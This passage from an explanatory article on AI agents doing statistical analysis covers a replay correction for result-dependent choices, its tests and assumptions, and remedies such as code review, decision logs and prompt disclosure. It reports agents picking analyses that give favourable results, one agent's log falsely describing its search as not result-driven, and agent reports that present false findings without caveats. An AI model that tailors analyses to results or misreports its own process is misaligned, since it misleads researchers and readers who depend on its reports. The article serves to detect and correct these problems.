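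The researcher can't observe Pr(S) directly, because she deliberately reruns the agent on far more favourable subsamples than would occur by chance. She has to weight the two groups by how common they would be if there were no effect:

Pr(S) = u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀

Here a₁ is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis again in the favourable group, and a₀ is the rate in the other group. In the immigration example, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.0123. It chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). The weighted rate is about 6.5%, so λ is 15.8 / 6.5, or about 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.0299, which is still significant but is weaker evidence than the reported p-value.

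The same analysis had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, because agents with different beliefs had often tried similar analyses and got similar results. The two methods therefore measure different things, and an ordinary m-value doesn't show that an agent ignored the results.

### How well the replay correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on datasets in which they knew the true effect. The table shows how often the agent's finding was significant at 0.05 before and after the correction. After the correction, a finding counted as significant only if the upper confidence limit for its corrected p-value was below 0.05.

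| Data | Agent's own p-value | After the correction | Test planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials without effects | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5%, by design |
| Data from three published studies, with a treatment that did nothing | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5%, by design |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

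The correction removed nearly all the excess false positives but also missed many real effects. With the smaller effect, the corrected test had only about a 50% chance of a significant result, compared with 79% for the planned test.

A researcher could also let the agent explore a random half of the participants and test its choice on the other half. Halving the sample makes the standard error √2 times as large. By the usual formula, the planned employment test would then detect the smaller effect about 50% of the time and the larger one about 86% of the time, close to the rates for the replay correction. This method requires only one run of the agent, but the researcher has to split the data beforehand and keep the second half hidden. The replay correction lets the agent use all the data.

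It is also expensive. The 5.1% result required 640 reruns for each original analysis, which would total about $1,075 at the belief experiment's cost of $1.68 per run.

Agents sometimes correct their own p-values by counting the tests they ran, but this count is unreliable. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction gave 0.053. When the researchers reran Sol on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended heavily on the run.

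The replay correction depends on several assumptions:

- The researcher fixes the request in advance and doesn't revise it after seeing results.
- The test would have the right false-positive rate if someone had chosen it in advance.
- The code is correct, and the agent accurately describes its analysis and recognises the same analysis in other words.
- The sampled units are independent. If patients from the same clinic are similar, the whole clinic has to stay together in a subsample. The method doesn't cover time series.
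- The agent's preference for favourable results is at least as strong in the subsamples as in the full data.
- The agent chooses the original analysis often enough for the researcher to estimate the rates.

The first assumption excludes much ordinary use, because nobody can rerun the decisions of a researcher who asks for another analysis when the first one disappoints her. The assumption about subsamples is also hard to check. The theory requires them to be a small fraction of the data, but in the immigration example they contained 16 of the 46 countries.

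Even if every assumption holds, the correction can't remove a constant bias. Suppose an agent always deletes incomplete rows in the imaginary trial and runs the same test. It chooses this analysis in every subsample, whether or not the result is favourable, so λ is 1 and the misleading p-value of 0.04 doesn't change. That p-value is about the patients who came to the visit, and no adjustment can make it apply to everyone who enrolled.

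### Reading the code and keeping a record

Somebody has to compare the code with the purpose of the study to find constant bias and plain errors. In the trial, printing the number of patients in each group after every step would help. A reviewer who sees the treated group fall from 500 to 400 and the control group from 500 to 450 has reason to ask who is missing. She can judge whether those patients should have been dropped only if she knows that the study is about everyone who enrolled, so the researcher should write down the estimand before requesting any code.

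In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people checking published studies found major errors, but they found fewer when they could use ChatGPT. Review by a second model is cheaper than human review, but it may miss a mistake that both models would make. Hullman expects automated checks to catch many real problems that human reviewers miss. She also fears that journals could turn science into a checklist if they adopt such checks without considering what the results mean.

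A decision log lists the choices in an analysis and the alternatives the agent tried. It is most useful if a program records what the agent did, since the agent's own explanation can be misleading. In the immigration example, GPT-6-Luna's log described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", but the reruns showed that its choice did depend on the results. Methods such as ForkSCOPE, which compares the decisions in a script with the written report, can help find choices that the report left out.

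Agents' written reports aren't a substitute for such a log. Gunsilius and colleagues tested four agents on simulated trials where every significant finding was false. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports with significant findings opened without giving a concrete reason to doubt the result.

Disclosing the prompts lets readers see whether the researcher mentioned a preferred result and what she left for the model to decide. This works only if she includes every conversation, because she could otherwise show one neutral prompt and omit nine earlier attempts. She should also give the model version and the date. Shin and colleagues name the models they used and the day they switched from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. They also list all 28 of their studies, including those they withdrew and those that failed.

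Researchers have begun to publish guidance for their own fields. In *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, Auslander (2026) warns computational biologists that AI output can directly become an analytical decision. Auslander worries most about plausible but wrong results whose origin is hard to trace, and notes that AI gives clinicians and laboratory biologists with little computational training access to advanced methods. King, Fong and colleagues (2026) wrote a guide for environmental scientists, *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development*. These are a perspective and an educational article, not experiments, so they can't show whether following such rules reduces errors.

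Researchers have tested some remedies much better than others. The best evidence concerns selection by agents, while the main protection against constant bias is still a person who reads the code and knows the study.

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a complete script | Result-dependent choice | Follows from theory; Shin and colleagues used a similar practice but had no comparison group |
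| Controls with known answers | Plain error, and bias that the researcher anticipates | Used by Shin and colleagues, also without a comparison group |
| Registering for the next model | Result-dependent choice of prompts | Tested on two labelling tasks, not on analysis code |
| Multiverse analysis and repeated runs | Spread | Repeated runs have exposed ambiguous questions, but only within the models' habits |
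| m-value | Spread, and results that depend on unusual choices | Applied to 897 human estimates whose correct values nobody knows |
| Replay correction | Result-dependent choice by an agent | Tested on data with known effects, with a fixed request |
| Code review | Plain error and constant bias | Tested on published studies with 2024 models, not on researchers' own AI-written code |
| Decision logs and disclosure | None directly, but they help others find all four problems | Logs have exposed selection in experiments; no test of whether disclosure improves published results |
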